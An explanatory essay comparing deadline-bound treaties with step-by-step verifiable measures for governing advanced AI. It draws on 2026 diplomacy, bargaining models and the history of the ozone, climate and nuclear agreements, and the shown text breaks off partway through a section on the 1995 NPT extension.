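# A treaty with a fixed date or step-by-step verifiable measures for governing advanced AI

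## What the two options are

Governments are trying to agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems and for weapons that use AI. Some governments and campaigners want a binding treaty with deadlines, while others want small steps that each side can check before it takes the next. Three events in November 2026 showed that the choice is still open. On 19 November, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 21 November, a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended without the binding treaty on autonomous weapons that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of the year, A News reported. Two days later, in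 Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

A date-bound treaty is a legally binding agreement that states must conclude, or whose duties they must fulfil, by a stated date. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for one four days before the Geneva conference opened. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they urged states to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. (An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets on the basis of sensor data rather than human input.)

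In the step-by-step approach, the parties agree on one limited measure at a time and check it before agreeing on the next. The US and China may have begun something like this. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). These measures are at most the start of a series, because they contain so little to check.

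The channel and the dialogue are confidence-building measures, which are limited acts, such as a hotline, a notification or a visit, that lower mistrust without restricting capability. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its commitments. The same act can serve either purpose. A tour of a Chinese data centre by American engineers builds confidence if they come as guests, but it is verification if they come to count chips against an agreed ceiling.

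A political commitment is a public promise between states that creates no legal duty. The Shenzhen understanding is one, and as is common with such commitments, outsiders cannot easily tell what each side promised. Bessent spoke of military decisions, while in the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work.

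A treaty takes longer to make. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and then each state ratifies it under its own law. The treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The rules for reaching decisions depend on where the talks take place. The Geneva conference operates by consensus, so any single state can block a decision. The convention behind it has 128 ratifying countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

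### Four kinds of date, and one alternative

People who argue about "a date" for AI rules may mean any of four things. Suppose that forty states are negotiating a cap on the size of AI training runs. Their invented treaty could include all four:

- A deadline for concluding talks. Delegations must adopt a text by 31 December 2027. This date puts pressure on negotiators only. If they miss it, no state has broken the law, and they can pick another.
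- A date for entry into force. The cap becomes binding on 1 July 2028, provided that twenty states have ratified by then. Many treaties name only the number of ratifications, in which case a signed text can wait for years.
- A date for completing a duty. By 1 January 2030 every party must have registered its large data centres with an inspectorate. A party that misses this date is in breach, and the others have grounds to respond.
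- An expiry date. The cap lapses on 31 December 2034 unless the parties renew it. Here inaction ends the restriction, so the burden falls on whoever wants to keep it.

A treaty is date-bound in the sense defined above only if it sets a deadline for talks or a date for completing a duty. A treaty that enters into force on a fixed day and commits its parties to reduce risks "in due course" is binding but not date-bound, because it sets no deadline for reducing them.

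Sources differ on what Guterres wanted states to do by 2026. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times describes that year as his deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons. But the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that he wanted states to have negotiated and concluded a binding instrument by then, according to A News. An earlier statement, Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), also reports that Guterres called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The second reading has better support. The difference affects how to judge a conference that fails to start formal treaty negotiations, because states would then be one decision away from meeting the first target but would still have to negotiate and conclude the whole treaty to meet the second.

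Dates are also set outside treaties. The September summit set one for the next US–China exchange on AI. Guterres's call in Barbados gave states a year, though the hosts' final declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, as Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* stressed. The US–China tariff truce, which Trump and Xi extended by two months in September, runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An expiry date of this kind regularly gives both sides a reason to meet and a chance to leave the arrangement.

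The alternative to a calendar date is a conditional trigger, a duty that starts when a defined event or capability occurs. In the invented treaty, inspections might begin as soon as any developer's model can carry out a complete cyberattack on a test network without human help. Guterres came close to this idea when he tied the pace of development to a condition without a date, saying in Barbados that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety" (quoted in allAfrica, 2026).

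With a trigger, negotiators don't have to forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, which is a real advantage when forecasts differ by decades. But somebody has to establish that the event has happened. This is harder than checking a date, because a developer can keep a test result secret and governments can argue over whether the test measured the right thing. A trigger therefore needs verification before the duty begins as well as afterwards. It may also go off too late, if the capability that starts the inspections is the one they were supposed to prevent.

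### Binding or political, at once or in sequence

The dispute tends to merge two questions. The first is whether the parties should bind themselves in law or make a political promise. The second is whether all the duties should start together or each should wait for the one before. Someone could want a treaty whose duties start in stages, or small steps that are legally binding. The invented examples in this table show the four combinations.

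| | All at once | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | A treaty bans a list of AI uses from the day it enters into force | A treaty fixes a final cap on training runs; parties first declare their data centres, then admit inspectors, then apply the cap |
| Political | Leaders issue one declaration with a full list of forbidden uses | Two governments open a hotline, then share incident reports, then invite visits, without signing a treaty |

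A treaty could therefore combine a binding end goal with staged steps, which gives each camp a good part of what it wants. The stages can begin on set dates, after trigger events, or once inspectors have confirmed the previous stage. But this design is harder to negotiate than either simpler option, because governments have to accept the final cap before they know whether the first inspections work. A party that has second thoughts can also stall the whole sequence by disputing the result of an early check.

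This design also raises the question of whether a binding long-term goal helps or delays the near-term verifiable steps, which comes up in nearly every arms control case the two sides draw on. It could help because governments that have accepted an end goal know what the hotline and the data-centre declarations are for and find it more awkward to stop there. It could also delay them through linkage, which means refusing one measure until another, often larger, one is agreed. A government might refuse even an incident hotline until its rival accepts a cap on training runs, for fear that the hotline would reduce the pressure to agree to the cap, while its rival might refuse the cap until the hotline has worked for five years. Bargaining models give reasons to expect either result.

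### What an AI agreement would limit

Some proposals set red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants red lines against autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and against those that directly target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them, according to A News.

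Other proposals would limit what goes into making the most capable models, and here the usual object is compute: the chips and calculations that developers use to train or run an AI model. Training consists of adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, through an enormous quantity of additions and multiplications. Each such calculation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the total for training a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

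6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A single chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years to finish, while ten thousand such chips would need about a week.

That arithmetic is much of why compute appeals to people who draft limits. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and hide it on a small drive. Ten thousand advanced chips need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity, and only a few companies can manufacture them, so an outsider has some chance of counting them. Governments already use access to compute as leverage. Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. The US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported.

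One difficulty, which the overseas rule points to, is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Another is that compute is only a stand-in for capability. When developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, a fixed cap allows more dangerous models than intended. A cap on very large training runs would also do little about an armed drone that runs modest software on its own chips, which is one reason campaigners on autonomous weapons ask for rules on use. Poorer countries have a different concern, because governments that are asking for more compute will want to know how a global cap would affect them. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI work, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

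Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and a treaty against building it would cover only such systems. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general. Its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China therefore covers systems that companies already sell, and an American promise about "SI" is not evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

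### The case for each

The case for a date-bound treaty starts from the shortage of time. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres warned that companies and governments are deploying AI faster than anyone can keep up with, including the people who build it. Human Rights Watch and its partners argue that without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, talks will keep stalling while armies buy the weapons and build their practice around them. Small steps may also never lead to real limits. Governments naturally begin with the measures they find easiest, and opening a hotline doesn't oblige them to go on to anything that would constrain them. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September and told reporters the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi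 agree to set up AI safety channel*. With a deadline, failure would at least be visible on a known day, and governments would have to explain it then.

The case for the step-by-step approach starts with the risks of a promise that nobody can check. If one state secretly breaks a cap, a state that keeps to it falls behind. Governments know this, so they either refuse to sign or sign and quietly prepare to cheat in case the others do. A violation that comes to light also makes later agreements harder to reach, because opponents can cite it for years. A deadline makes these problems worse if it pushes negotiators to adopt a text before anyone has worked out how to inspect compliance. Limited measures give both sides an immediate benefit and a record of each other's conduct. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that Washington and Beijing might start with "something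 relatively easy" to show results and build trust. However, he had farm trade in mind and named AI and chip controls among the contentious issues, so his advice might well leave AI until late.

Much of this disagreement depends on how fast AI capability grows compared with how fast states can learn to check one another. If capability grows much faster, step-by-step measures will probably arrive too late, but an early treaty would also take effect before its inspectors had reliable methods. Advocates of a fixed date have to show either that adequate methods already exist or that a binding date would make governments build them sooner. Advocates of steps have to say which step would first impose a limit, and what would make a reluctant government take it.

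## What theory says about deadlines and the order of steps

A government that distrusts its rival can learn something about it from a small deal before risking a large one. Charles Osgood, a psychologist, built a Cold War strategy around this idea. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side announces a modest concession, carries it out on the promised date and invites the other to respond with a concession of its own choice. If the rival responds, the next concession goes a little further. If it doesn't, the initiator tries other small moves. Throughout, the initiator keeps enough weapons to deter an attack.

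Osgood thought this could work because the superpowers already matched each other's build-ups. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, that this habit gave some hope they would match reductions too. Supporters usually cite President Kennedy's conciliatory moves towards Moscow in 1963 as a successful trial. GRIT needs no negotiation to start, but the side that moves first carries the first risk alone, and a rival that takes the concession for weakness may accept it and give nothing back.

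### A pilot before the full deal

A little arithmetic shows why starting small can make sense. Suppose that a government is weighing a deal with a rival. If both comply, the government gains 10, in whatever units it uses for security and prosperity. If it complies and the rival cheats, it loses 30. It thinks the rival is reliable with probability 0.6. Signing the full deal at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6,

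so the government should refuse, even though it thinks the rival will probably comply. It would need a reliability above 0.75 to sign.

Now let the two sides run a pilot at one tenth of the stakes, where mutual compliance brings 1 and being cheated costs 3. They go on to the full deal only if the pilot holds. An unreliable rival that cheats at the first opportunity gives itself away in the pilot, and the government never risks the 30. The sequence is worth

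(0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3) + 0.6 × 10 = −0.6 + 6 = 5.4.

The pilot on its own loses 0.6 on average, but it lets the government find out whom it is dealing with, and here that information is clearly worth the loss.

But a clever cheater would behave well in the pilot and cheat in the full deal. The government would then gain 1 from the pilot and lose 6 in the full deal, for a total of −5. It can protect itself if it has some idea of how many unreliable rivals are patient enough to do this. If half are, a rival that has passed the pilot is reliable with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which is exactly the break-even point. If more than half are, the government should stop after the pilot, however well it went.

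How fast the stakes grow matters, because a cheater who expects them to rise tenfold next month has good reason to behave until then. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who are unsure of each other, jointly set the stakes of their relationship and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. He found an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which they begin with low stakes. In the best equilibria of a related model, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the outset, and untrustworthy ones reveal themselves quickly, unlike when the partners can keep renegotiating. This is some reason to fix the schedule of steps in advance, which supports having a treaty even if its duties start in stages.

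Some laboratory evidence also supports raising the stakes slowly. In the experiment in *One Step at a Time* (2020), a group succeeded only if every member contributed the required amount. Groups whose required contribution rose gradually were more likely to succeed at high stakes than groups that faced high stakes from the start. However, nobody in this kind of game gains by holding back when all the others contribute, so the result is much more useful for understanding how to build confidence than how to catch cheaters.

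### What delay costs

A pilot takes time, and the opportunity for a full deal may disappear in the meantime. A friendly government can lose an election, or one side can pull so far ahead that it no longer wants a limit. If the probability of losing the opportunity is *q*, the sequence is worth 5.4 − 6*q* at a reliability of 0.6. At a reliability of 0.8, the sequence is worth 8.2 − 8*q* and the immediate deal is worth 2.

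| Chance that the full deal vanishes during the pilot | Reliability 0.6: full deal at once | Reliability 0.6: pilot first | Reliability 0.8: full deal at once | Reliability 0.8: pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 5.4 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | −6 | 2.4 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | −6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | −6 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Going straight to the full deal is the best choice with the more reliable rival once *q* exceeds about 0.78, but it is never the best choice with the less reliable one. If *q* is above 0.9 with the less reliable rival, the government should make no deal at all. So in this example, urgency is a reason to skip the pilot only if the full deal is already worth signing.

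Campaigners for a deadline can reasonably answer that all of these figures measure the outcome against having no deal. If an unrestrained race is itself very dangerous, being cheated isn't so much worse than having no deal, and 30 is too high. If the loss is 10 instead, the immediate deal is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, even with the doubtful rival. People who disagree about whether to rush may really disagree about how bad the race would be.

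The example treats reliability as a fixed trait, but a government that keeps a small promise because it has little to gain from breaking it may well break a large one. It assumes that the government always detects cheating in the pilot, though detection may be the hardest part of an AI agreement. It ignores that the rival has doubts of its own and may turn the pilot down. The pilot can also change *q*, since a success might win over a sceptical legislature, while a row over one minor breach might end the talks. The example also values the full deal at 10 whenever it begins, but if AI systems become more dangerous every year, a cap tight enough at the start of the pilot may be too loose by the end.

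### Steps that nobody can take back

Governments can reverse some steps more easily than others. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, modelled two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. They mention disarmament as an example, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once a state has destroyed them.

Irreversibility is attractive because neither side can go back on what it has done, but it also rules out the usual punishment for cheating, which is to reduce one's own cooperation in return. A player who feels cheated can only refuse to go further, so there must always be a next step to withhold. An immediate jump to full cooperation cannot last in this model, because neither player would have anything left to withhold.

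One of their examples shows the pace. Each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and each period counts for 80% as much as the one before. Full cooperation is a level of 1. On the best path that both players will stick to, they start at 0.4, and solving the equation for the following periods gives 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59. The level keeps rising towards 0.8 but never exceeds it, because close to full cooperation another joint step gains the players very little, while each still benefits substantially from letting the other go first. More patient players get closer to 1.

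This result gives a reason to doubt that small steps will eventually add up to the whole agreement, but it also counts against an all-at-once treaty whose duties nobody can undo. How far it applies depends on whether the measure can be reversed. A government can quickly stop answering an AI incident hotline, so it can still threaten to do so, but it can't take back what foreign engineers have already seen in a data centre.

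In trade, sunk costs can have a more encouraging effect. Chisik (1998) modelled countries that specialise and invest in serving a particular partner as tariffs come down. They would lose those investments if the relationship broke down, so the penalty for cheating grows and they can sustain lower tariffs than at the start. Early steps on AI would have this effect only if they led companies or ministries to build something that depends on the agreement, which a hotline seems unlikely to do.

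### Long-lasting deals and shallow ones

Before governments can enforce an agreement they have to settle on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a long future helps with enforcement and gets in the way of settling the terms. In his model, two states would each rather have either of two possible deals than none, but they disagree about which is better. Both hold out, at a cost, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating while the other complies but both lose if both cheat. If any cheating ends cooperation for good, a deal holds as long as, for each state,

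*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)].

Here *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future and Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond. The state earns *a* per unit of time while it cheats undetected and *z* while both comply, and it loses *c* while neither complies. Patience and quick detection can substitute for each other, and halving the detection time helps as much as halving the discount rate.

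Patience has the opposite effect on bargaining. When a deal will last longer, each side gains more from better terms and is more willing to wait for them. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states have about a 63% chance of reaching agreement within a year. If the discount rate falls to 5%, the expected wait doubles by his formula from one year to two, and the chance of agreement in the first year drops to about 39%.

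He saw the same logic in the early Cold War. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. A government that expects to win the AI race has a similar reason to wait.

Fearon acknowledges weaknesses in the model. It allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can usually find a compromise between them. When a full range of compromises is available, some models produce immediate agreement and others still produce long standoffs. He also had no good way to measure how much leaders discount the future, so his historical cases illustrate the argument more than they test it.

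It is also hard to judge from actual negotiations which obstacle matters more, because governments that expect to be unable to enforce a deal may never negotiate seriously. The negotiations that do take place will mostly involve arguments over terms. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). States comply with most of the agreements they sign, but this may be because those agreements ask little of them. The three call this shallow cooperation and argue that deeper cooperation would need stronger enforcement. Fearon objected that if weak enforcement were keeping states from large gains, their leaders should be visibly frustrated and busy looking for better ways to monitor each other. He pointed out that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had not shown that American and Soviet leaders felt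 that way.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later suggested a different sequence in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), in which a treaty begins with demanding duties for the few states that want them and admits others afterwards, rather than beginning with small duties for everyone. Newcomers then have to accept the existing standard, whereas a treaty that includes everyone from the beginning tends to settle at what reluctant members will tolerate. This approach suits problems on which a small group can make progress by itself. It is less suited to limiting the largest AI training runs, because a group without the United States or China would leave out many of those runs.

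Inspections can speed up detection, but they also teach inspectors things that they could use in a war, a drawback the formula above leaves out. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) centres on this trade-off. An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but that transparency may also expose the inspected state's weaknesses. If no level of inspection can reveal cheating without exposing those weaknesses, the two sides can't have a deal even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Fearon quotes Nikita Khrushchev making much the same complaint, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," when the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him that inspectors wouldn't spy.

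Small steps help with this only if they let the parties develop a way of checking that reveals less. Admitting the same inspectors to one building first and fifty later only postpones the problem.

Expiry dates partly solve the problem with long deals. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that states often don't know how an agreement's gains will be divided. They can sign for a limited term, see who benefits and then renegotiate. This fits Fearon's finding that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, since they have less to hold out for.

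An expiry date may also tempt a party to cheat as the end approaches, when it has little future cooperation to lose. Fearon gives this problem little weight because it tends to disappear in models where the players are unsure when the last period will come. His argument is less reassuring for a treaty that states its end date. A realistic prospect of renewal would do more to reduce the temptation to cheat.

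### What deadlines do to negotiators

A deadline for the talks has a different effect from a date that applies to the agreement itself. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported four laboratory experiments on such deadlines. Pairs of strangers bargained by computer for a fixed time over lottery tickets, which determined each person's chance of winning a prize. If they reached no agreement, neither could win. The agreed terms varied a good deal between the experiments, but in all four a large share of the agreements came in the final seconds.

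The same thing happens outside the laboratory. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) mentions a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself. A conference that has agreed on nothing a week before its closing date may therefore be normal, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is about to succeed.

Their own experiment shows that a deadline can also change how much each side gets. Two players divided 25 tokens, worth five cents each. One player made offers, and whenever the other refused, the proposer had to raise the offer or end the game, leaving both with nothing. In games that ended in agreement, responders received an average of 13.34 tokens without a time limit, 11.48 with a three-minute limit, and 10.52 with a one-minute limit. A proposer with a deadline can wait until the last moment to make an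 offer, leaving no time for a better one.

The deadlines also seem to have prevented some agreements. About 87% of the games without a deadline ended in a deal, compared with 80% of those with a three-minute deadline and 78% of those with a one-minute deadline, calculated from the number of players and rounds that Gneezy and colleagues report. Other experiments have found effects in both directions, and people dividing $1.25 are in a very different position from governments negotiating over weapons. Still, anyone who proposes a deadline should ask who will be able to make the last offer. At a treaty conference, it may be the chair, who drafts the final text. Under a consensus rule, it may equally be a state that is willing to leave without a treaty.

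In the model in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011), extending a deadline makes things worse when the parties are stalling and better when they are in deadlock. Stalling parties stop making concessions but resume near the deadline, while deadlocked parties stop for good. A finite deadline works best when the conflict between the parties is neither very small nor very large.

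All this assumes that the deadline is real. Trade negotiators have often set their own deadlines, which Fearon judged "largely useless" for getting anyone to make a final offer. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. Congress had set that date, and the administration had not asked for an extension. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, even dates set by Congress passed without a deal, while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. A UN target year for an AI treaty looks more like a deadline that negotiators set for themselves than one set by Congress.

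### What a distant goal does to the next step

A long-term goal can act on the steps before it in several ways, some helpful and some not:

- It can make a small step legitimate. Officials who propose to share data on AI incidents have an easier time at home if their government has already accepted that the most dangerous systems need limits.
- It can give the steps a direction, so that data centres start by reporting the figures that inspectors of a later cap will need.
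- It can invite linkage, as when India refused to join the nuclear test ban without a timetable for disarmament.
- It can set off a rush to build before the limit applies. Developers who expect a cap in 2030 have a reason to finish their largest models in 2029.
- It can make people complacent. A minister who has signed up to a goal for 2040 can claim to have dealt with the matter and leave the cost to a successor.

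Drafters can reduce the rush to increase activity before a treaty limit takes effect by basing the limit on a year that has already passed. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. For most developing countries, it calculates the limit partly from their consumption in 2020–2022, which was still in the future when they agreed to it. A country could therefore earn a larger allowance by using more of the gases in those years. The Montreal Protocol, which Kigali amended, had avoided this problem for industrialised countries in 1987 by using 1986 as the baseline.

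Linkage and complacency are harder to prevent through treaty drafting. A state that uses linkage usually cares more about the large measure than the small one, and it may be right that it will lose its bargaining power once the others have what they want. Complacency depends on whether any duty falls due soon. If a treaty with a distant goal also sets a first duty for the next year, voters and other governments can check compliance while the minister who signed is still in office.

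### Ozone and climate

The ozone agreements are probably the best example of a sequence of steps that led to real limits. In Vienna in 1985, governments signed a convention to cooperate on research and exchange information about the ozone layer. The convention set no limit on any chemical, but governments also agreed to work towards a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, if possible by 1987. They met that date with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which the industrialised parties promised to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then to halve it by 1999. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end it altogether by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries do the same. Two years later they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

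The parties took one step at a time, but from Montreal onwards each step was legally binding and had dates. They could agree on the first cuts without accepting a complete ban. The protocol was also fairly easy to tighten. Experts review the science at least every four years, and the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. The new schedule then binds every party without another round of ratifications. A state that joined in 1987 therefore accepted a procedure for making further cuts without knowing how large they would be.

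It also helped that only a small number of companies made CFCs and that substitutes were on the way. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. The parties mostly relied on each other's own reports, but atmospheric measurements provided a check without access to factories. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising, and a year later another study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nobody has yet found a similarly convenient way to detect secret AI training runs.

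The climate talks began in the same order and went much worse. A framework convention in 1992 set a general aim, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits with dates. Industrialised countries were to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average over 2008–2012, while developing countries had no such limits. Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States kept to this linkage and never ratified the protocol, which entered into force only in 2005.

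Nearly all the industrialised states that stayed in met their targets, some by buying credits from others, while world emissions kept rising. This is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected. Russia, for instance, had promised only to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen far below that after its economy collapsed. The parties later agreed on a second round of limits for 2013–2020, but ratification took so long that the limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day they covered.

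The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires its parties to submit a national plan every five years, each more ambitious than the last, and to report on their progress. They choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them. This brought in nearly every country, including China and India, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. But the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025. The dates have also had limited force. Fewer than one party in ten submitted its new plan by the February 2025 deadline, and the agreement provides no penalty for being late.

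## Nuclear disarmament by timetable or one step at a time

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can belong as nuclear-weapon states, while all other members promise never to acquire such weapons. In return, Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no date for disarmament.

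This duty is legally binding but very hard to enforce. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude such negotiations as well as pursue them. NTI, a non-profit group working on nuclear risks, describes the finding as unanimous, but advisory opinions are not binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without deciding whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. If the duty had included a deadline, it would have been much easier to prove that a state had missed it than that it had negotiated in bad faith.

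### Three timetables

Three well-known plans tried to supply the missing date.

| | Gorbachev, 1986 | Rajiv Gandhi, 1988 | 28 delegations, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stage | Five to eight years: the superpowers halve the weapons that can reach each other, leaving at most 6,000 warheads | 1988–1994: they halve their strategic arsenals; production of weapons and testing stop; talks begin on a replacement for the NPT | 1996–2000: states negotiate an elimination treaty, end testing, declare their stocks and take weapons off alert |
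| Middle stage | From 1990 at the latest: Britain, France and China join in; all five scrap their tactical weapons | 1995–2000: other nuclear powers join in; one worldwide verification system starts by the end of the century | 2000–2010: the treaty enters into force; states separate warheads from missiles and store them under international supervision |
| Final stage | From 1995 at the latest: all five destroy the rest by the end of 1999, with on-site inspection | 2001–2010: all nuclear weapons go | 2010–2020: states convert the weapons factories and eliminate the last weapons |

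Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, sent his plan to President Ronald Reagan in January 1986. Some American officials thought it was a publicity ploy and others saw an opportunity, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Reagan publicly welcomed the plan in his *Statement on the Soviet Proposal on Nuclear and Space Arms Reductions* (1986) and recalled that he had called for total abolition in 1983. Privately, he told his advisers to agree on the overall aims and then press Moscow for a concrete agreement with verification, which he expected would show that the Soviets weren't serious. The next day he signed a directive that offered no new initiatives on strategic or space weapons. The shared goal gave the two governments something to discuss, but at first neither changed its terms.

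Gorbachev also made the first cuts conditional on both sides giving up space weapons, according to the text of his letter published by the National Security Archive. Reagan refused to give them up. At Reykjavik that October, the two men discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons but failed to agree because of the same condition. Early in 1987 Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the rest of the package, and by December he and Reagan had signed a treaty eliminating them. His plan had helped to identify this step by proposing to eliminate those missiles in Europe at the first stage, but the step became possible only when he stopped making it depend on the others.

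Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, wanted a binding commitment by all nations to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2010. His speech to the UN General Assembly, printed in the United Nations' *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Fourteenth Meeting* (1988), described the opening stage in much more detail than the later ones. States that could build a bomb but hadn't, which at the time included India, would promise not to. He called his measures "integrally related", though he allowed some flexibility in their order.

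The political scientist George Perkovich judged these proposals "too lofty to have a practical impact", as quoted in CNDP's *Tackling the U.S.-North Korea Standoff*. In May 1998, during what would have been the middle stage of Gandhi's plan, India tested nuclear weapons. The Informal Group on RGAP 88, an Indian panel that wanted to revive the plan, later acknowledged that some foreigners had seen India's campaign for abolition as a cover for its own weapons programme. It argued that India had since become more credible because it now had weapons to give up.

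In 1996, 28 developing countries in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that operates by consensus, proposed a phased programme for eliminating nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Proposition de programme d'action pour l'élimination des armes nucléaires* (1996) describes all the measures as "inextricably linked", although their order within each phase doesn't necessarily reflect priorities. That December the General Assembly voted 110 to 39, with 20 abstentions, for talks on elimination "within a time-bound framework" (United Nations, 1997). Such votes aren't legally binding, and the talks never began.

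Later versions of the timetable postponed the dates. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, submitted *Elements for a Plan of Action for the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* to the 2010 NPT conference, with a first phase running from 2010 to 2015. In the Movement's 2018 paper of the same title, the first phase ran from 2020 to 2025. A timetable that starts again each time somebody resubmits it puts little pressure on anyone. Its supporters can fairly reply that the nuclear powers never accepted any of these dates, so nobody knows what effect an agreed timetable would have had.

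Linking everything does protect the bargaining power of the non-nuclear states. They would lose much of it if they accepted curbs on the spread of the bomb first and left disarmament for later. The Canberra Commission, a group of experts that Australia convened in 1996, took a middle position. It wanted a firm commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons but chose not to set a date, and it insisted that no state should feel threatened by further disarmament at any stage.

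### What the non-nuclear states sold in 1995

The NPT itself had something close to an expiry date. Its members had to decide, 25 years after it entered into force, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This was the best chance for the states without nuclear weapons to ask for something in return for extending it. Indonesia and several other countries proposed renewable periods of 25 years, which would have given them the same chance again in 2020.

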